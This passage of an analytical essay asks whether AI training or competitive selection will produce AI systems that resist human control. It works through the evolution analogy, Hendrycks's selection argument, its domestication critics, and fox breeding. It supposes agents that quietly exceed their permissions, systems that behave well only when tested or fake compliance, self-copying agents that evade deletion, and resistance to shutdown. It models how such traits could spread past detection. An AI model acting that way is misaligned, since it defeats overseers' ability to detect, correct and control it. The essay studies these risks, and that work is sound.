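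Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with upbringing. They argue that if everyone around a child considers it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will almost certainly grow up to agree, so "you do get what you train for". But if upbringing is the right comparison, we should also count the cases where it failed to teach obedience, such as the many people born into slavery who rebelled. One could reply that those people had human needs that a new network lacks. But the moneylending example is weakened by a similar difference, since the child had a human brain ready to absorb the morals of its group.

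Comparing AI training to a human lifetime instead of to evolution doesn't remove every mismatch either. People's values differ from genetic fitness and also from whatever would give them the most reward during their lives. In a later essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would stimulate his reward circuits very strongly. So a trained system may end up wanting neither what its designers intended nor the reward itself. This could be reassuring, because a system that doesn't care about reward has no reason to seize control of whatever dispenses it.

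### A designer can still be surprised

Byrnes accepts that natural selection is a poor model for AI training, but he finds this less comforting than Pope does. In the same essay he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who has foresight and good intentions but isn't all-knowing. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev wants to make humans who will be good at spreading their genes. She gives them brains that can learn, a dislike of pain, a liking for sweet food, and curiosity to make them explore. She tests the design in Africa and fixes some faults. Once satisfied, she leaves, and she comes back in 2025.

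Much of Ev's design still works, since people still like sweet things and avoid pain. But she also finds them sitting indoors, exploring imaginary worlds in video games. People who dislike the appetite she gave them take drugs to suppress it, and others take hormones to prevent pregnancy. In Byrnes's thought experiment, Ev also made wasps and trees, which surprised her too, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Humans surprised her far more because they kept changing their own circumstances. An AI system that could invent things might surprise its designers in the same way.

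Ev's story answers the objection that evolution had no intentions, without assuming that evolution resembles gradient descent. The main remaining difference is that Ev went away for a hundred thousand years, while nobody has to leave an AI system alone for that long. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a difference, but he doubts that people will keep supervising closely once AI systems are discovering things faster than anyone can follow. He thinks testing before release helps much less than supervision, since he has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet says he has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

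### The sharp left turn

Soares's "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's capabilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not, as he thinks happened with humans. Soares points out that people landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because brains that evolved for a very different life could already do the work. But the people who did it did not start caring about genetic fitness.

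Soares argues that the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad goals. A system that reasons poorly will fail at physics, business and programming, and these failures push it toward the same accurate ways of thinking. He calls this an "attractor well", meaning that many different starting points lead to the same place. Nothing similar pulls a system toward the goals its developers prefer. For example, if an engineer overestimates the strength of steel, the bridge will fall down. But if a competent engineer cares only about money, the bridge stays up and nothing about it reveals the motive. Developers can correct a bad goal only when it leads to behaviour that they notice and penalise.

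Pope's answer is that human progress sped up so sharply because people began to pass on some of the learning that had previously been lost at death. If a brain makes two small changes to itself every second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them, while natural selection makes one change to the species' genes. Most animals lose nearly all of what they have learned when they die, but humans preserve some of it by teaching one another. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

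AI training has no comparable waste. Developers keep the weights a network has learned, rather than deleting them after a billion steps and making one small adjustment to the next network. They also train on what people have already written. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a carmaker whose cars exploded because it fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn almost nothing about their own cars from this. He accepts that AI progress could still speed up in other ways, such as by AI systems doing AI research, but he expects this to be less abrupt and to leave time for experiments.

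Byrnes thinks Pope has explained only how people pass on ideas. People also judge which ideas make sense, discard the rest, and build on what remains. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. A system with this ability could go far beyond its training without escaping any bottleneck of the kind Pope describes. When Byrnes wrote this, he believed publicly available AI models had little or none of this ability, but he expected later systems to gain it.

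Even if Pope is right that capabilities will grow slowly, good behaviour might fail to spread along with them. Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue that good behaviour should, if anything, spread further than capabilities, because knowing what people want is usually easier than achieving it. Byrnes illustrates their view with engineered plagues, which he firmly opposes although he has no idea how to make one. An AI system could likewise learn that people object to something long before it could do it. Byrnes thinks this argument succeeds if the system has a robust motive to do what people want, but that this motive is in doubt when a system keeps gaining new ideas and options.

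### The dispute of 2025

These disagreements came up again when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. In a short review, MacAskill called the analogy with evolution a fine way to give a layperson the gist of AI training and to show that a trained system may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. But he thought it was a bad guide to how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals. He argued that developers have foresight and can do several things that evolution could not. They can observe a system in a wide range of environments, including ones they design to make it fail. They can shape individual minds in detail and partly see inside them. They can also train a system not to want to multiply or gain power.

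For resistance to control, the most important difference between evolution and AI training is what they reward. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction in every generation, whereas a developer can reward an AI system for letting people switch it off. If humans resist control in large part because survival was always rewarded, their example gives little reason to expect resistance from a system trained to accept being switched off.

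The researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the book. On Gillen's reading, it uses evolution only to show that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. It then relies on further premises to conclude that the problem is too hard for present methods. These are that some of the complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some appear only after an AI system has thought for a long time, changed itself, or built other AI systems. Gillen argued that listing differences between AI development and evolution doesn't refute any of these premises. Others answered that the book isn't nearly so precise and that few readers would have understood it this way.

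Gillen's version is the better argument, but it relies much less on evolution. The history of contraception can't show that mismatched goals are hard to spot or fix, because nobody was watching early humans' goals and trying to fix them. Support for those premises has to come from experience with AI.

One participant in the discussion thought that evolution still offered a lesson about new situations. Human circumstances changed in a consistent direction, from few options to a great many, and with more options people found better ways to satisfy their desires than the ways selection had favoured. The participant argued that an AI system that goes from answering questions to being able to seize power would undergo the same kind of change, and that how it would then behave is hard to test safely. Giving the system power in small amounts would be like handing a rebellious general one battalion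 at a time. Staging a fake opportunity would be like trying to convince someone that they rule the galaxy to see how they behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try, because a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be difficult to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people could see problems and correct them. Their optimism therefore allows for some AI systems resisting control, as long as people can see the early cases and survive them.

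Developers could see and learn from early cases of resistance if a system resisted at every opportunity, because it would reveal itself while it was still weak. Repeated testing would be much less effective against a system that calculated its chances, as the coffee robot did, because that system would cooperate until it expected to win.

The title of the Mechanize essay refers to another complaint, that the theory makes predictions about superhuman AI but none that anyone could check sooner. Soares had partly conceded this in 2022. He wrote that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected had already appeared. He called this an inconvenient property of his view and said he was naming in advance the evidence that wouldn't change his mind. Doing so is more candid than explaining the evidence away afterwards, but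 outsiders still have few ways to check whether he is right. Carlsmith argues that if people who worry about AI treat a model's strange behavior in a new situation as evidence, they should treat good behavior in one as evidence too.

Carlsmith also questions how much depends on whether the lesson transfers. He thinks AI systems may well end up with strange motives, but that people only need a system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to escape control, not one whose wishes for the distant future exactly match theirs. An image classifier can sort photographs of cats reliably even though it doesn't process them quite as people do, and he thinks a system with an odd mixture of motives could be similarly reliable. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with systems smarter than humans.

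### Whether the human case adds any evidence

In a further reply to MacAskill, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares restated their argument without mentioning evolution. The colleague argued that training for success tends to produce a mixture of internal drives that balance out under training conditions, that today's AI systems show signs of such mixtures, and that companies' repairs seem shallow, such as safeguards that stop working when a user switches to Portuguese. Anyone who finds these three steps convincing has no obvious need for the analogy with evolution.

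Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, had raised this question in an earlier discussion. He accepted that a system could pass every test in training and still behave badly elsewhere, but he doubted that people's indifference to their genes gave any additional reason to expect this. The researcher he was talking to largely agreed. Many different goals would produce the behaviour that training requires in certain situations, so nobody should assume that the system has acquired the intended one. The researcher thought the human example was hardly evidence of anything once someone understood this.

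The better the special features of natural selection explain humans' indifference to fitness, the weaker the evidence that indifference provides about AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI training usually leaves a system's goals undetermined and a 50% chance that it usually determines them. If it leaves them undetermined, perhaps because optimization in general does, the chance of finding that humans don't pursue fitness might be 0.9. If it determines them, the chance might still be 0.6, because selection acts through a small genome and our ancestors had no concept of fitness that it could make them value. Learning about humans then raises the first possibility from 50% to 60%. An experiment on real networks whose result was nine times as likely under the first possibility as under the second would raise it from 50% to 90%.

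If evolution is irrelevant to AI training, its failure to produce fitness-seekers is no reason to expect danger, but critics of the analogy would still need other evidence that AI is safe. People don't yet understand training well enough to predict from first principles what goals a large network will develop, so for now even a weak example is slightly useful.

Garfinkel suggested that people who do use the human case should look at more of it, such as violence. Random violence often got our ancestors killed or driven out of their groups, although by high estimates they killed an average of about 0.25 people each. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and would give up a lot to avoid committing it. The aversion has carried over to modern life fairly well, but it's weaker in some people, can give way under strong incentives, and fades when the method is unfamiliar, as with a drone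 strike. He graded this a B minus as evidence about whether AI systems would keep an aversion that training had given them.

The other researcher thought even that was generous, because AI systems don't live through anything like human prehistory. He suggested asking the same questions about language models. People know far more about the text that shaped a language model than about the conditions that shaped early humans. They can also train a model in an "ancestral environment" they choose, then change its circumstances and see which habits last.

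## Whether competition will select for AIs that resist control

AI systems could still evolve through selection, even if AI training is a poor match for human evolution. Companies release many models, make more copies of the ones that sell, withdraw the ones that don't, and build new versions out of old ones. If systems that are hard to switch off or correct are copied more than others, they will become more common, even if nobody wants this and no system plans it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in 2023 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

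Hendrycks has to show that selection among AI systems will happen and that it will favour resistance. Unlike the comparison with human rebels, his argument doesn't depend on whether humans resist control because they are intelligent or because they evolved, since AI systems that evolved would have both traits.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection, none of which requires DNA or even living things. Members of the population must differ from one another (variation), some variants must leave more descendants than others (differential fitness), and descendants must resemble the individuals they came from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention).

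Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and insecure, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread into a rival's product without anything like biological reproduction.

He argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users will adapt their systems to different goals, which creates variation. Developers build new models by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data, network designs and training environments that worked before, so there is heredity. And people will copy or imitate some systems far more than others.

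Critics mostly accept that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but this establishes very little on its own. Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that also meet them, and a century of competition between car designs has not produced a car that resists its driver. He replies that car designs aren't agents, while AI systems increasingly are. He concludes that natural selection among AI systems is assured and that only its intensity is in doubt, but it is also uncertain which traits it will favour.

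### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered. The mother then mates again sooner, which helps the male spread his genes even though he doesn't intend to. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

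Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that a company can easily deactivate and another that daily operations depend on so heavily that deactivating it would be a nuisance. The company is much more likely to switch off the first. The second lasts longer and so has more influence on later systems, whether or not it wants to survive. Hendrycks thinks loose rules could also give a system an advantage. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes earn its owner more money.

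Selfishness in this sense can include self-sacrifice. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but it protects relatives that carry the same genes. By the same logic, a line of AI systems could evolve so that any single copy accepts being shut down, but the line as a whole is very hard to remove.

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether the same causes might make AI systems kind to people. One cause is kinship. Under a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, selection favours helping another individual when

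relatedness × benefit to the other > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so kin selection favors helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. An AI system's relatedness to a person is effectively zero, because helping the person does not spread the AI's design through kinship. Kin selection therefore would not favor helping, however much the person gained. Hendrycks adds that kinship would probably make things worse, because AI systems would be related to each other. People are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and he points out that we wouldn't like to be in the position of cows.

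Reciprocity is more promising, because it requires only that each side can return the other's help. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. But humans now have plenty to offer AI systems, including chips, electricity, repairs and customers. Hendrycks's claim is about a later time when AI systems can provide all this for themselves. How well reciprocity protects people therefore depends on how long AI systems need them, and on whether people use that need to reward the right behaviour.

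### The arithmetic of selection

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It splits the change into two parts. The first is the covariance between the trait and the rate of copying, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average difference between copies and the individuals they came from. In roughly the form that Harris gives it:

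change in z̄ = Cov(f ÷ f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait and z̄ is the population average. The individual leaves copies at rate f, and the average rate is f̄. The trait's average value among those copies is z′. The final average weights each individual by the number of copies it leaves.

Suppose some AI agents ignore limits on their permissions whenever the limits slow them down, and so finish 88 tasks in the time other agents take to finish 80 (the numbers are invented). Companies copy agents in proportion to the tasks they finish, so the evading agents leave 10% more copies in each generation. Let z be 1 for an agent that evades limits and 0 for an agent that obeys them, so that z̄ is the share of evaders. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero.

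Suppose evaders start as 1% of the population. The covariance is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 0.001, so their share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in one generation, which few people would notice. But the covariance grows as evaders become more common, and when they are half the population, their share rises by 2.4 percentage points in one generation. They make up about 54% of the population after 50 generations.

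How long 50 generations would take depends on what counts as a generation. A company that released three new models a year would need almost 17 years. Agents that copied themselves every hour would need about two days.

If developers look for evaders and remove a fraction d of them in each generation, the evaders' advantage falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − d), which is less than 1 when d is more than about 9%.

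| Evaders removed each generation | Share after 50 generations | Share after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 99% |
| 5% | 8% | 45% |
| 9.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.002% | Almost none |

Developers in this example need to catch less than a tenth of evaders, but they have to do so in every generation. This result is much more hopeful than the title of Hendrycks's paper suggests. Developers would have to catch more if evaders had a larger advantage. If evaders left twice as many copies as other agents, for example, developers would have to catch half of them in every generation.

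Developers can also change the second term of the equation, which animal breeders could not. They can retrain an evader instead of removing it, so that its copies are obedient. If retraining works on more than about 9% of the evaders' copies in each generation, the evaders' share falls as before. But in Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors, people decide how much computing power each system gets and have no control over what it designs, so they would control only the first term.

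### How detection can favour hiding

Removing evaders also changes which kind survives. Suppose developers catch 20% of obvious evaders in each generation but only 5% of subtle ones, and that 99% of evaders are obvious at the start. After 50 generations, evaders have fallen from 1% of the population to less than 0.1%, but about 98% of those left are subtle, and they are gaining on the obedient agents by 4.5% per generation. If nothing else changed, subtle evaders would be a majority of the population about 210 generations after the start.

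Developers could prevent this by improving their methods until they catch more than 9% of the subtle evaders as well. The effort of hiding may also reduce the number of copies subtle evaders make. If it reduces that number by 5%, their advantage falls to 1.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.99, and they slowly die out.

Hendrycks gives real cases of tests that encouraged concealment. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that societies have punished bullies for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency to bully, because people who have it mostly restrain themselves when they expect punishment. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could survive selection in the same way. It would only have to behave differently in the situations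 that developers check, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

### Selection by people who look ahead

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make the fullest objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals are reproduced, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck, and whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success.

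Typical animal species are among the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are much less Darwinian, because they copy themselves without mutating. AI systems would also be somewhat less Darwinian than animals, because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers often redesign a system instead of making small changes to it.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight choose which AI systems to copy, which they call domestication. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. This process met Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show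 that AI will evolve, and then predicts its character from cases of blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

This is a strong objection, and the Price equation makes it easy to state. The equation applies to wild animals such as wolves and to bred animals such as poodles. Obedience spreads only if obedient animals leave more offspring, and a breeder can arrange that they do.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he says that competition mostly dictates what people select. A company that would prefer a cautious system will still deploy a reckless one if its rivals would otherwise win, so it chooses what blind selection would have chosen. He gives the history of AI as an example. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Developers later gave up that transparency for the greater abilities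 of neural networks.

Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and this competition, along with better engineering and regulation, has made flying much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the cost of the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

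These examples refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but they are weaker evidence about traits that customers can't see. A plane crash is impossible to hide and everyone agrees that it is bad, whereas an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions and delivers the work early may look to its owner like a better agent. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than a reactor and has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail. They rightly reply that breeders' selection wasn't blind even though breeders knew nothing about genes, but they also mention that breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

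They also consider AI systems that pretend to be docile to pass selection. They first respond that such a system must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the argument about scheming machines, but it doesn't apply to the subtle evaders, which spread without scheming. Their second response is better. Deception could build up by natural selection only if each generation were slightly more deceptive than the last and developers never reacted. In the example above, the subtle evaders became a majority only after about 210 generations in which detection methods didn't change.

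*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and says that people select AI to be submissive, even "slavishly pleasing its users". This makes an AI that seeks conquest less likely, but a habit of pleasing people could lead a system to tell evaluators what they hope to hear, which would make its faults harder to find and correct. Hendrycks lists appearing useful separately from being useful because either one can get a system copied.

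### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people lose control of it. This closely resembles the distinction between domestication and blind selection.

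Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are much less confident that breeding is safe. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as thicker wool, that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction, whereas AI developers are breeding for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. The researchers also warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

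Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, denies that intelligence brings a wish to escape. He returns to chess programs, which now play far better than any person but are no harder to control than before. However, skill at chess doesn't help a system get around restrictions, whereas skill at programming or persuasion may. The three researchers' claim also doesn't require AIs to want to escape. If more capable systems leave fewer signs of misbehaviour, the same checks will catch fewer of them and could remove too few evaders to keep them in decline. This would matter only if evading limits helped a system to spread, which greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

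The two sides also disagree about current research. The PNAS paper says that some methods are moving toward an ecosystem, and its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly has a language model rewrite coding agents and then tests the results. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it gets to produce a successor. He seems to be right about this. The program's search for new designs is open-ended, but people still set the standard by which agents are judged, so it is a breeder scenario by the three researchers' own definition.

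Boudry also argues that misbehaviour currently harms a model's prospects, because companies train that behaviour out of the next version. He cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that models have scored better over time on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for aligning them.

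If Rinehart is right, competition is rewarding companies for making models behave as people want, the opposite of what Hendrycks expects. But a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would also score better, so we can't tell from better scores how many faults the tests miss. Domestication also requires developers to keep selecting against misbehaviour in each generation.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's commentary, and the three researchers answered it in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people will only be able to evaluate complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and that this makes it difficult to rule out rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million tasks. A hundred thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.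 If the released system performed ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by their outward behaviour for thousands of years. They did, but a flaw they overlooked in one dog affected that dog and perhaps some of its puppies, while a developer who overlooks a flaw in a model may run a million identical copies of it.

They also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry thinks this principle has done harm, for example when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of coal. He accepts that a weaker version may be reasonable where a disaster would be irreversible. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, so it provides no evidence about whether selection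 will favour resistance.

### Many selectors

Breeding requires someone to control reproduction. But some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, alter and share them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this resembles ecology more than husbandry, because hobbyists, businesses and criminals all influence which versions spread. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select for holding people's attention, and someone else for getting past filters.

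Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred the world's dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, often without much thought, and dogs became extremely varied. He suggests that when many people with different tastes select AI systems, the systems are less likely to all develop in one direction, such as toward dominance. If a criminal breeds a model for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

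Boudry is right that this selection isn't blind, but it may not need to be blind to produce AIs that resist control. Some people will deliberately select for resistance, for instance by removing a model's tendency to accept its developer's restrictions. Users with very different aims, such as a trader, a games designer and a fraudster, might also all prefer an agent that keeps working instead of stopping to ask permission. Selection could then make many separate lines of AI less likely to stop and ask, even though they differ in other ways.

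Open weights also make it much harder to remove models that have gone wrong. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw every copy in an afternoon. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can find all the copies or remove even a tenth of the bad ones in each generation. As Boudry says, the variety of users may well prevent a uniform population of domineering machines, but it doesn't enable anyone to keep resistant variants rare.

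### What formal models add

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen asked in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. He wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to reflect that people can set terms for AI systems, as employers do for workers, and stop investing in the ones that shirk.

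Several such models now exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, comes closest to what Cowen asked for. In their model, an AI system can spend some of its resources on helping people or all of them on copying itself. Helpful systems spread only if they get some advantage that selfish ones don't, because both kinds benefit from a thriving human population.

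Lo and Zhao argue that shared failures can favor helpful AI systems over selfish ones. Systems of the same line run on the same weights and equipment, so one fault can bring down most of them at once, and people then decide which to restore. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose selfish systems double in number in a normal generation, while helpful ones multiply by 1.8. Every tenth generation, a failure replaces the usual growth, and people restore 60% of the helpful systems but only 20% of the selfish ones. After ten generations, one selfish system has become about 102 and one helpful system about 119. The helpful systems grow more slowly in normal generations but end up more numerous because people restore more of them after the failure.

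If people can't tell the systems apart well and restore 50% of the helpful ones and 30% of the selfish ones, the result reverses. One selfish system becomes about 154, and one helpful system becomes about 99. Selfish systems would also win if they could restore themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours no helpfulness at all if the accuracy of people's choices is below a certain level or AI self-sufficiency is above a certain level. They note that accuracy plays a role similar to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. People could therefore make up for their lack of kinship with AI by rewarding the right systems, as long as those systems need people.

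Accuracy may be hard to sustain because checking how AI systems behave takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, including people who never check. The same collective action problem discouraged captives from joining a revolt. In the model, selection can favour people who leave the checking to others.

Lo and Zhao find that penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range, and that stronger ones can favour apparent compliance or evasion instead. False alarms are one way this can happen. Suppose a system loses 10 points by behaving well, and inspectors wrongly punish 5% of well-behaved systems. A system that misbehaves openly loses nothing unless it is caught, but inspectors catch half of these. A system that misbehaves while faking good behaviour loses 12 points by faking, and inspectors catch only 1% of these. With a penalty of 10 points, systems that misbehave openly lose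 the least on average. With a penalty of 30, well-behaved systems lose the least. With a penalty of 100, well-behaved systems lose 15 points on average and systems that fake good behaviour lose 13, so the penalty favours faking.

Harris similarly argues that if systems reproduce according to how people judge them, evolution will increase both their real ability and their success in deceiving people. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would help with abilities that can be measured clearly, but it is hard to design a test of willingness to accept correction that a system can't pass by pretending.

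*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) finds that improving detection alone reduced the share of deceptive beliefs in its simulations but also reduced the models' fitness. A single company that accepted such a loss might fall behind its rivals, as Hendrycks fears. If regulators imposed the same standard on every company, roughly as they do in aviation, none would gain by avoiding it.

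In these models, selection can favour either obedience or resistance, depending on how well people recognize good behaviour and how much AI systems still need humans. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because nobody has measured these quantities in the real AI industry.

### Systems that copy themselves

Hendrycks and the leading critics of his argument agree that AI systems would evolve to resist control if people lost control of the systems' reproduction, but they disagree about how close those conditions are. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems competing in a truly Darwinian way would resist being reprogrammed or switched off, as people do. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

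Müller and colleagues think they are close. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They concede that these abilities did not come from evolution. Natural selection could shape such systems only if they kept copying themselves outside anyone's control, with inherited differences that affected which of them lasted. Attempts to delete them would then favour the ones hardest to delete.

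Boudry expects that somebody will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose, and that nobody will be able to remove them completely. He still doubts that they would destroy civilization. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won permanently. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. People could also use obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses don't evolve on their own and none can plan. His last suggestion also works only if domestication has produced AI systems that people can trust.

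Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell how near the danger is. Developers would check whether an AI system can make copies of itself, pass on its memories or tools, and vary them. They would also check what pressures determine which versions last, and how much access the system has to the outside world. Rana and Singh want the makers of powerful agents to keep records of descent, as breeders do for pedigree animals. The argument that competition will select for resistance depends on whether systems that evade limits leave more descendants than those that obey, and these records could also show whether they do.

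## What breeding, digital evolution and symbiosis show

Biologists have pedigree records for foxes, and computer scientists have them for small evolving programs. In both cases, people selected for or against traits that affect how easy a population is to control. Nobody has pedigree records for AI systems that would show whether evading limits helps them leave descendants.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

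In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia. He wanted to know whether choosing parents only for friendliness to people would also produce other features of dogs, such as floppy ears and curled tails. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death.

The team started with 30 males and 100 females, as Trut explained in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class. The highest class, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. In later years the team let only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. The researchers didn't train the foxes and kept their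 contact with people brief, so that any lasting change would come from breeding.

Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they were 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the 20th, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

A standard formula in animal breeding helps to explain the speed:

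change per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of their whole generation)

Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against an experimenter. Dugatkin (2018) says in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that roughly the tamest 10% became parents. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their pups should be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the previous generation. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox tamer than almost any of the founders.

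The institute also bred a second line of foxes for aggression. The two lines share an evolutionary past, yet one seeks people out and the other attacks them. This counts against the idea that having evolved is enough to make a creature resist people. Whether it resists depends on which behaviour helped its ancestors to reproduce.

### The founders, and the missing otters

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade, photographed in 1922 with one of his foxes in his arms, sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Popular accounts often say that Belyaev started with wild foxes, and even Dugatkin describes the founders as amounting to a wild population. Some of the Canadian foxes already had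 white patches or floppy ears, so these traits can't simply be side effects of Belyaev's selection for tameness.

The criticism weakens the result about tameness much less. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ from the others in heritable ways. They attribute the speed of the change to friendly foxes already in the founding population, and Trut had acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. The same institute had far less success with wild river otters. Only eight of 50 captured otters contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up.

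The otters matter because we usually hear only about the species that people managed to domesticate. Lord, Larson and Karlsson point out in a later reply to critics, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, that all domesticated animals are tame partly because tameness is how we define domestication. A list of dogs, sheep and cows therefore doesn't show how often breeding for docility works. AI developers do start with some advantages over the otter breeders, since language models can already produce cooperative behaviour and developers can copy any model they like.

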